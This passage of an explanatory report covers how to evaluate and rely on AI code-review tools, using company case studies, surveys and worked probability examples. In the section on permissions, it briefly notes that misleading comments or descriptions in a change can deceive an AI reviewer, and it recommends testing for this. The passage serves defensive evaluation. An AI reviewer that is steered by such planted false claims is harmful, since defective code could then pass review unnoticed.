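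A company can get better evidence by introducing the tool to its teams in random order. With 12 teams, it could draw lots and give the tool to three more each month. Each month, it would compare incidents, repairs and waiting times between teams that have the tool and teams that don't yet have it. A busy season or a new coding agent would affect both groups, so it wouldn't distort the comparison as it could in a before-and-after study of one company. Starting with volunteers is still a sensible way to find faults, but the comparison should exclude their results because they are probably keener on the tool than their colleagues.

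### Tracing defects that escape

After release, the team should trace each escaped defect to the pull request that introduced it and look up what the reviewer did there. Rewind's system makes this link automatically whenever an incident report mentions a pull request. The records are most useful if they include findings that the tool withheld:

| What the records show | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| The reviewer reported the defect and the author ignored it | Clearer comments, or fewer false alarms |
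| The reviewer found the defect but a filter removed it | A lower threshold for that kind of defect |
| The reviewer never found the defect | A better model, more context or a different kind of check |
| The review crashed or never ran | A rule that sends such changes to a person |

A count of zero incidents is reassuring only if the number of changes is large. Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 AI-approved pull requests, and developers reverted none of them. Intercom also reports revert rates of 0.53% for AI-written backend code and 5.39% for human-written backend code. Even if the approval process contributed nothing, 100 changes would have no reverts 59% of the time at the lower rate and 0.4% of the time at the higher rate. How much the pilot shows therefore depends on which kind of code it contained. Intercom's reviewer also does not approve large changes, which are probably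 riskier.

Customer.io, which makes messaging software, had a longer run without failures. Bates reports no production incidents from 500 AI-approved changes in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. The 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate is about 3 in 500, or 0.6%. That would be a good result if such changes usually caused incidents 2% of the time, but it would be meaningless if they were documentation fixes, which rarely cause incidents anyway.

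### Failures that only deployment reveals

OpenAI could object that so much testing delays the most useful evidence. Trębacz and colleagues write that external deployment provides "outcome signals that offline grading simply cannot" and tests whether laboratory improvements carry over to unfamiliar code. They add that using the reviewer inside OpenAI revealed inconsistencies in test data the company had trusted.

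Some failures do appear only in use, such as Google's outdated import rule and DoorDash's endless loop. But a few thousand volunteers were enough to expose the first, and exposing the second took real pull requests rather than readers. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. At that scale, a fault that produced one harmful comment in every 1,000 reviews would affect 100 pull requests a day until someone noticed.

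OpenAI's argument is a good reason to include shadow mode and a gradual rollout in the evaluation. The tests on known defects are still needed, because deployment also reveals few of the defects that the AI reviewer misses.

### Separate results for different kinds of change

The team should report results separately by severity, language, change size, old versus new code, and human versus AI authorship, because an average can hide a serious weakness.

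Severity matters because a reviewer may score well on average while finding mostly trivial problems. Programming language also matters. AutoCommenter's confidence scores were distributed differently for Python than for other languages, so a single threshold removed too many Python comments. DoorDash reports similar acceptance rates for its server, iPhone and web code, but recall could still differ among them.

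Large changes may exceed what an AI reviewer can handle. Rewind doesn't use its reviewer on changes above roughly 10,000 lines. The test set should include changes near the team's chosen size limit, since performance may decline well before it. The team should count bugs in the changed lines separately from bugs already present in the surrounding code. The test set should also include some changes made after the model's training ended, because the model may have memorized older public code and its fixes.

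The evaluation needs separate results for AI-written code because OpenAI's reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code than in human code. Bond and Ketkar (2026) add in *Building uReview* that accuracy matters more when coding agents read the reviews. An agent may act on a wrong comment that an experienced developer would dismiss.

These divisions quickly make the groups small. If 174 cases were spread evenly over five languages, each language would have about 35, and a 33% detection rate would have a margin of error of 16 points. Dividing the cases by all five characteristics at once would leave only a handful in each group. The team should therefore look at one characteristic at a time and decide beforehand which groups must pass. For the online shop, these might be high-severity bugs and changes to the payments code.

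### A higher bar closer to the merge

The same model can behave differently in different settings, even within one product. Google wanted AutoCommenter's comments to appear in the editor in under a second, but the search method that tripled the tool's output took about two seconds. Google therefore used that method for code review and kept the faster one, which produced fewer comments, for the editor. Results from one setting therefore can't replace results from another.

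The pass marks in this table are proposals, apart from the range for useful comments, which combines Uber's target of 75% with Google's of 80%:

| Place | Evidence needed | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Known defects and sound changes, given only as pasted code | A published detection rate; the model asks for missing code when the answer depends on it |
| Editor | The same tests at the editor's speed, and tests of any edits the tool makes | Edits break working code less than 1% of the time |
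| Pull-request comments | Also incident replay, shadow mode, a trial and a gradual rollout | Developers rate 75–80% of comments useful and find more defects in total |
| Merge gate | All six stages, repeated for the gate itself | At most 2% of sound changes blocked; no unfinished review counts as a pass; a named person can overrule a block |

Several of these marks need large samples. To show that edits break working code less than 1% of the time, a team needs about 300 edits without a failure.

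An AI reviewer that can approve changes needs stronger evidence than any in the table. Cloudflare's internal reviewer, for example, approves clean code and blocks serious problems. Such a tool should pass two separate tests, one for false blocks and one for missed defects among the changes it approves. Rewind's tool can never be the only approver for changes to authentication, encryption or the rules on who may approve code, and a person must merge any change that a bot wrote.

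### Permissions, running code and stored data

An AI reviewer needs to read the repository and post comments. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* says the app asks for read and write access to a repository's contents, issues and pull requests. According to Anthropic's main documentation, Code Review itself only reads the contents, and the wider access serves other Claude features. A team can limit the app to chosen repositories, and should start with ones that contain no secrets. The team should also check that the app can't change the main code without a pull request.

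A reviewer that runs code will execute whatever the author of the change wrote. DoorDash's reviewer runs on remote machines with a full copy of the repository. Such a machine should hold no customer data or passwords for live systems, have little or no internet access, and be deleted after the review. Text in a change can also mislead the reviewer, so the test set should include changes whose comments or descriptions make false claims about the code.

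The team also needs to find out what data the provider stores, for how long, and whether it uses that data for training. Anthropic's Code Review is unavailable to organisations that have asked the company to retain none of their data or that use its settings for HIPAA, the US law on health records. Anthropic collects the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts on comments and uses them to adjust the reviewer. Atlassian says it doesn't train its reviewer on customers' content. It used more than 50,000 of the tool's comments in its own repositories to train the filter that removes unhelpful ones.

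### Who should run the tests and what they should publish

The tool's maker can run the largest tests on known defects, but it can't replay a customer's incidents or measure how the customer's developers respond. Each team should therefore run at least a small replay and a period in shadow mode on its own code. The people who adjust the reviewer shouldn't choose the hidden cases or judge the results. When Google wanted to know why AutoCommenter's ratings had stopped improving, it asked 15 developers from other teams to rate about 370 comments without seeing the original users' verdicts. These developers rated 60% of the comments useful, compared with 54% for the original users.

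Published results should include the number of cases, defects found, defects missed, false alarms on sound changes, and reviews that crashed, so that readers can recalculate the percentages. They should also include the model version, instructions, tools and date, who or what judged the comments, and the variation between runs. Companies can publish all this without revealing their code. Datadog's "roughly 22%" would be much more useful with the exact number of incidents and the number of comments Codex made on each.

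### When to retest and when to withdraw

Any change that can alter the reviewer's comments should lead to a new test. Uber periodically runs newer models on a set of changes with known problems before choosing one, and Rewind lists a model upgrade that quietly worsens the tool's judgement among 13 risks it assessed. The amount of testing can depend on what changed:

| What changed | Tests to repeat |
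|---|---|
| Instructions, filters or thresholds | Known defects and sound changes |
| The model | The same, incident replay and a short period in shadow mode |
| A new language or kind of project | Known defects from that project, then shadow mode |
| A new place or power, such as a merge gate | Every stage that the new role requires |
| Nothing that the provider has announced | A small fixed set of cases every month |

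The team should also compare versions defect by defect. Suppose that, out of 174 defects, a new version finds 10 that the old one missed but misses 20 that the old one found. Its detection rate is nearly six percentage points lower, but if the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large in either direction would still arise by chance about 10% of the time. The team should read the 20 lost cases, because one severe security hole among them could justify keeping the old version.

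The team should agree on the conditions for withdrawal before release, when it has less reason to defend the tool. Often the team can withdraw just part of the tool. When Google discovered the outdated import rule, it suppressed the affected comments at once because retraining the model would have taken too long. But suppression can also hide correct comments, so Rewind's suppressions expire after 90 days unless somebody justifies them again. Meta monitored review times as it released later models and was ready to return to the previous model if reviews took longer.

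| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Developers reject nearly all comments of one kind | Switch off that kind and set a date to reconsider |
| A new version misses severe defects that the old one found | Return to the old version |
| The gate blocks more than 2% of sound changes | Let the tool comment but not block |
| An unfinished review appears as a clean one | Require a human review until the team has fixed the fault |
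| A serious defect escapes in an area where the tool replaced a person | Restore the human check for that area |
| The tool exposes private code or changes code without permission | Disconnect it immediately |

A team can restore human review only if it has people who can still do it. If the shop stops reviewing every change to its email templates, somebody should still review a random sample. That person will notice some of what the tool misses and know the templates well enough to take over if the team has to switch the tool off.

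## How far a developer should rely on the tool

Even after a thorough evaluation, each developer must decide how far to rely on an AI review in place of her own checking. She relies on the tool when she edits her code because of a comment, or merges without reading further because there were no comments. Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, her expectation that the tool will do its job well. She can trust a tool and still check its work because a mistake in the payments code would be expensive, or distrust it and follow its advice because she has no time to investigate.

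*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) says that trust guides reliance when people can't fully understand the automation they use. This applies well to language models, since nobody can work out in advance which bugs a model will miss. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls overreliance "misuse" and links it to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Underreliance, or "disuse", means rejecting help the automation could have given. A developer can do both with the same tool if she dismisses its comments as noise but takes a clean review as approval.

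Trust should match what the automation can do, which Lee and See call calibration. It should also closely reflect differences in capability (resolution) and be specific to particular functions or times (specificity). A developer might reasonably trust an AI reviewer's comment about a missing error check but not one about refund policy, and be more careful for a few weeks after the provider changes the model.

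### What developers say about trust

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the latest large survey, asked how far people trust AI output in their work. Of the 14,304 who answered, 48.0% trust it when they can easily verify it, 16.3% trust it only for low-risk tasks, and 16.3% trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Another 6.6% trust it even for important decisions, while 12.3% don't trust it for most tasks.

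Stack Overflow adds up the four trusting answers and reports that 87% of developers had some trust in AI output in 2026, compared with 31% in 2025. The two figures aren't comparable because the answer options changed. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI tools in 2025 and 46% distrusted it. A developer who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks counts towards the 87% in 2026, but could easily have been among the 46% in 2025.

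*How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reports on a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people by DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software teams. In the survey, 65% relied on AI at least a moderate amount, but only 24% trusted it a lot or a great deal, which DORA calls a trust paradox. Most of that gap arises because the reliance figure includes the middle answer and the trust figure does not. If "moderate" answers are excluded, 28% relied on AI a lot or a great deal, close to the 24% who trusted it that much.

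Distrust doesn't always lead to checking. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed over 1,100 developers. Exceeds AI's *AI Developer Sentiment 2026* reports that 96% of them did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. The 48% would exclude even a developer who skips the check on one trivial change a month.

These surveys asked about AI output in general. In Newman and colleagues' survey, which asked about review comments, 89% of respondents said they had checked whether AI comments on pull requests they reviewed were valid or relevant, and 4% mostly ignored them. So most developers seem willing to question a comment, but the surveys show much less about what they do when the tool doesn't make one.

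### Measuring appropriate reliance

Later research has tried to make well-matched trust measurable. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) define calibrated trust as a match between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is, and describe methods researchers have used to achieve it. The vocabulary is still unsettled. The keywords of a systematic review by Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) include "appropriate trust", "warranted trust", "justified trust" and "appropriate reliance".

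A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires watching what people do with both good and bad advice. Suppose a reviewer posts 100 comments, of which 80 are correct, and three developers respond differently:

| Developer | Correct comments accepted | Wrong comments rejected | Right decisions | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 100% |
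| Accepts 80 at random | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 | 80% |
| Checks each comment, with some mistakes | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 | 80% |

The last two developers both accept 80% of the comments, which matches the tool's precision, but one makes far better decisions. Accepting at random is worse than accepting everything. To calibrate her reliance, a developer therefore has to tell good comments from bad ones rather than aim for a particular acceptance rate. Checking the comments is worthwhile only if the four extra right decisions justify the time it takes.

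### What a clean review is worth

A developer can check a review comment against the lines it refers to. When the tool leaves no comments, she has nothing specific to check, and the value of that result depends on how often the tool misses problems.

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives that value. Let d be the share of changes that are defective, r the share of defective changes in which the tool reports the defect, and s the share of sound changes that get no comment:

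risk after a clean review = d(1 − r) / (d(1 − r) + (1 − d)s)

Suppose 20% of changes are defective and 80% of sound changes get no comment. Out of 1,000 changes, 200 are defective, and 640 of the 800 sound ones get a clean review:

| Share of defects caught | Defective changes with a clean review | All clean reviews | Risk after a clean review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 133 | 773 | 17% |
| 72% | 56 | 696 | 8% |
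| 90% | 20 | 660 | 3% |

The best systems in the tests by Pereira and colleagues achieved a rate of roughly one third, and Claude Opus 5 achieved 72% in CRBugBench. With the weakest tool in the table, a clean review lowers the risk only from 20% to 17%, so the developer should check the change almost as carefully as she would without the tool. With the strongest tool, the risk falls to about a seventh of what it was.

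The starting risk matters as much as the tool. If half of all changes to a difficult module are defective, a change that gets a clean review from the 90% tool still has an 11% risk of being defective. If 5% of routine changes are defective, that is more than twice the risk of merging a routine change without review. A developer who knows which changes tend to go wrong can use that knowledge even when she knows little about the tool.

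Among other simplifications, the calculation treats a review as clean whenever the tool misses the defect, whereas a real tool may miss the defect and comment on something else. If such unrelated comments appear on 20% of changes, defective or not, the risk after a clean review is about 14% for the tool that catches one-third of defects and 2.4% for the one that catches 90%. The simpler version also implies, oddly, that a clean review would raise the estimated risk of a defect if the tool caught fewer than 20% of defects.

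It also assumes that detection rates from a benchmark hold for the developer's own code, that the review finished properly, and that every defect is equally likely to be detected. If the code's author has already removed the easy bugs, the tool will catch a smaller share of those that remain, and a clean review will be weaker evidence that the code has no bugs than the table suggests.

Separating defects by severity makes the result more useful. In tests by Pereira and colleagues, GPT-5-mini with a repeated search found 48.8% of the high-severity bugs and 26.0% of the medium-severity ones. Suppose the 20% of changes with a defect consists of 5% with a severe defect and 15% with a medium one. After a clean review, the risk of a severe defect falls by a third, from 5% to 3.3%, while the risk of a medium one falls only from 15% to 14.3%.

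The mere presence of a comment is also weak evidence that a change is defective. With the one-third tool, 67 defective changes and 160 sound ones get comments, so a comment raises the risk of a defect only from 20% to 29%. But the developer can read the comment and check it. Once she has dealt with it, the rest of the change still needs as much attention as it would after a clean review, because fixing one reported bug is no reason to think it was the only one.

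### Whether to believe a confidence label

Some AI code reviewers score their findings, and others can report only their highest-confidence findings. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* is therefore wrong, taken literally, to describe AI tools as incapable of signalling uncertainty. But a signal helps only if it is accurate, which a team can test with its own data.

The test is to group findings by stated confidence and compare each group with the share that turn out to be correct. Take an invented sample of 150 findings:

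| Stated confidence | Findings | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| 70% | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| 40% | 40 | 18 | 45% |

The 90% label is too high. Even with a margin of error of 12 percentage points, the true share is unlikely to be above 84%. The other two groups are within their margins. A single figure for the whole tool is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

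average gap = (50 × 18 + 60 × 5 + 40 × 5) / 150 ≈ 9 percentage points

Useful labels need to separate correct findings from incorrect ones, as well as have a small gap. Overall, 62% of these findings are correct, so a tool that labelled every finding "62%" would have no gap, but developers couldn't use the labels to decide which findings to read first. The labels in the example separate findings only weakly, because those labelled 90% are correct not much more often than those labelled 70%.

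The person judging the findings shouldn't see the labels, because they might accept a doubtful comment as correct if it is marked "90%". The sample should also include findings that the tool normally hides, so the team can tell whether it is withholding many correct ones, as AutoCommenter did at first.

Severity labels need a separate test because they describe how much harm a problem would do if it were real. An "important" finding can be a false alarm, and a "nit" is often correct. A team can ask engineers to rate the severity of confirmed findings without seeing the tool's labels, then compare their ratings with the labels.

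There are few recent figures for AI reviewers themselves. Trębacz and colleagues write that giving the Codex reviewer more computing time mostly improves its calibration and reduces false alarms, but don't publish a comparison of stated confidence with correctness. The AUC figures from Khullar and colleagues measure only how well the scores rank working patches above faulty ones. A model that gave every working patch a 60% chance of being correct and every faulty one 55% would have a perfect AUC, even though none of the patches it rated at 55% worked. Without figures for the tool she uses, a developer can reasonably use confidence labels to decide what to read first, but she shouldn't skip checking a finding just because its label is high.

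### Habits that help, and the evidence for them

A developer should review her own change before she opens the AI review. She can note which requirements she compared with the code and which unusual inputs she tried, so that she forms her own view before the tool directs her attention. The evidence for this is indirect. In other AI-assisted work, asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has reduced over-reliance, and developers in the Microsoft study rated self-review as one of the most helpful changes to the process.

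The next step is to run the tool before asking a colleague for a review, so that the colleague doesn't spend time on bugs the tool can find. Many OpenAI engineers use the `/review` command in Codex before they share their code, and Trębacz and colleagues say it often catches problems, though they don't say how often. One engineering manager told Newman and colleagues that he asks everyone to run the team's review agent before creating a pull request, and that he repeats the review himself to see whether they did. The researchers warn that this may not free colleagues to concentrate on design, because authors and reviewers look at a change differently.

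When the tool reports a bug, the best way to check is to write a test that will fail if the bug is real. For the refund function, the developer would call `refund_due` with day 30 and expect the full amount. She should take the expected result from the shop's policy, not the comment, which may misstate the policy. If the test fails, the bug is real, and she can keep the test to catch the bug if it returns.

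If the test passes, the comment may still be right about some other input, so the developer should spend a little longer on a severe claim before rejecting it. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 28% of respondents found AI feedback difficult or time-consuming to verify at least half the time. A comment about design usually has no test, so the developer has to ask somebody who knows why the code is written that way.

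A developer can check her impressions of the tool against results by keeping her own record of its hits and misses. For each finding, she notes the kind of problem, whether the finding was correct and how she found out. When a bug turns up later, she adds what, if anything, the tool reported about the change that caused it. One person's record is too small for fine distinctions. If 15 of 20 findings are correct, precision could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so colleagues should pool their records. But even a few misses of the same kind justify extra care with that kind of change.

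The evidence that such feedback helps is weak. It comes mainly from participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues who did better after seeing their results. At the company Newman and colleagues studied, 25% of those asked about improving AI review had fed people's corrections back into the tool's instructions or context.

A developer should check the tool's output most carefully where the tool lacks context. Interviewees told Newman and colleagues that AI does poorly with old code that mixes current and outdated patterns, because it can't easily identify which to follow. Another interviewee works in repositories with 22,000 to 25,000 projects, where the tool may never find the one that shows how the company does something. In one case, an AI-written change fixed the reported problem but broke mail viewing in almost all other situations, and the team noticed only after merging it.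 Such a change can pass its tests and look sensible to anyone who doesn't know the product.

Missing context explains only some of the misses, though, since the models in CRBugBench often failed to recognise bugs in files they had opened.

### A beginner in a chat window and an expert in familiar code

A beginner who pastes a function into a chat window may not know what other context the model needs, and she is less able than an experienced developer to recognise a wrong answer. Her safest approach is to ask for an input that makes the code fail, then run the code on that input. If the code handles money, passwords or other people's data, she should show it to an experienced developer, however confident the reply sounds.

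A developer who is an expert in the codebase she maintains can often reject a false alarm in seconds because she knows that the calling code rules it out, so she can tolerate a tool that makes more comments. A review with no comments is a greater risk for her, because familiar code is easy to skim and the lack of comments reinforces her expectation that the change is fine.

A developer's skill can matter more than the tool. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. If those rates applied here, the 17% risk that remains after a clean review from the one-third tool would fall to about 15% if a beginner then found nothing wrong, and to about 8% if an advanced programmer found nothing. The groups were very small and the task was different, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, a beginner's failure to find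 a bug is probably not much of a second check.

Experts can also be beginners in parts of their own company's code. Interviewees at Microsoft used AI to understand pull requests more often when they didn't know that part of the code, or when the change was large or complex. Developers benefit most from the help in these cases, but they are also least able to notice when an explanation is wrong. They should use the AI's summary as a guide to what to read, and leave the approval to someone who knows the code.

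Reviewers also used to adjust their effort to the author. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that he used to review changes less rigorously when he knew the author usually wrote working code. Now that he can't tell how much of a change the author wrote or read, he feels that every pull request needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's. If the author told him how she made the change and what she checked herself, he would again know some of what he needs to decide how closely to review it.

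### Should the product do the calibrating?

One could object that developers under pressure won't keep records or apply Bayes' rule, so the product must calibrate their reliance for them. Research on automation partly supports this objection. Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation, and find that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict how people will use it. The developers who most need this advice probably wouldn't follow it, though careful ones would.

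When an AI code reviewer finds no issues, it could also list what it examined and what it couldn't access, and state how many known defects it catches in the language of the code. When it does report an issue, it could attach a failing test if it can produce one. Developers would only have to read this extra information.

But the product can't fully determine how far a developer should rely on it. It lacks information about the team's unwritten rules and about how often the team's changes are defective, which is half of the clean-review calculation. Its maker also has a commercial reason to describe its performance favourably. And if the product displays "3% risk remaining", somebody still has to check whether about 3% of such changes go wrong, as with any other confidence label.

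The objection is strongest against expecting every developer to work this out for every change. A team can do it once and turn the results into a few rules. In the online shop, one person could go through the pooled record every few months and decide that a clean AI review is enough for spelling corrections on the help pages, that a colleague must read changes to the refund rules whatever the tool reports, and that nobody acts on a finding about refunds without a failing test. The other developers would then only need to remember which rule applies to the code they are changing, and the hosting site can automatically enforce the requirement that a colleague read refund changes.
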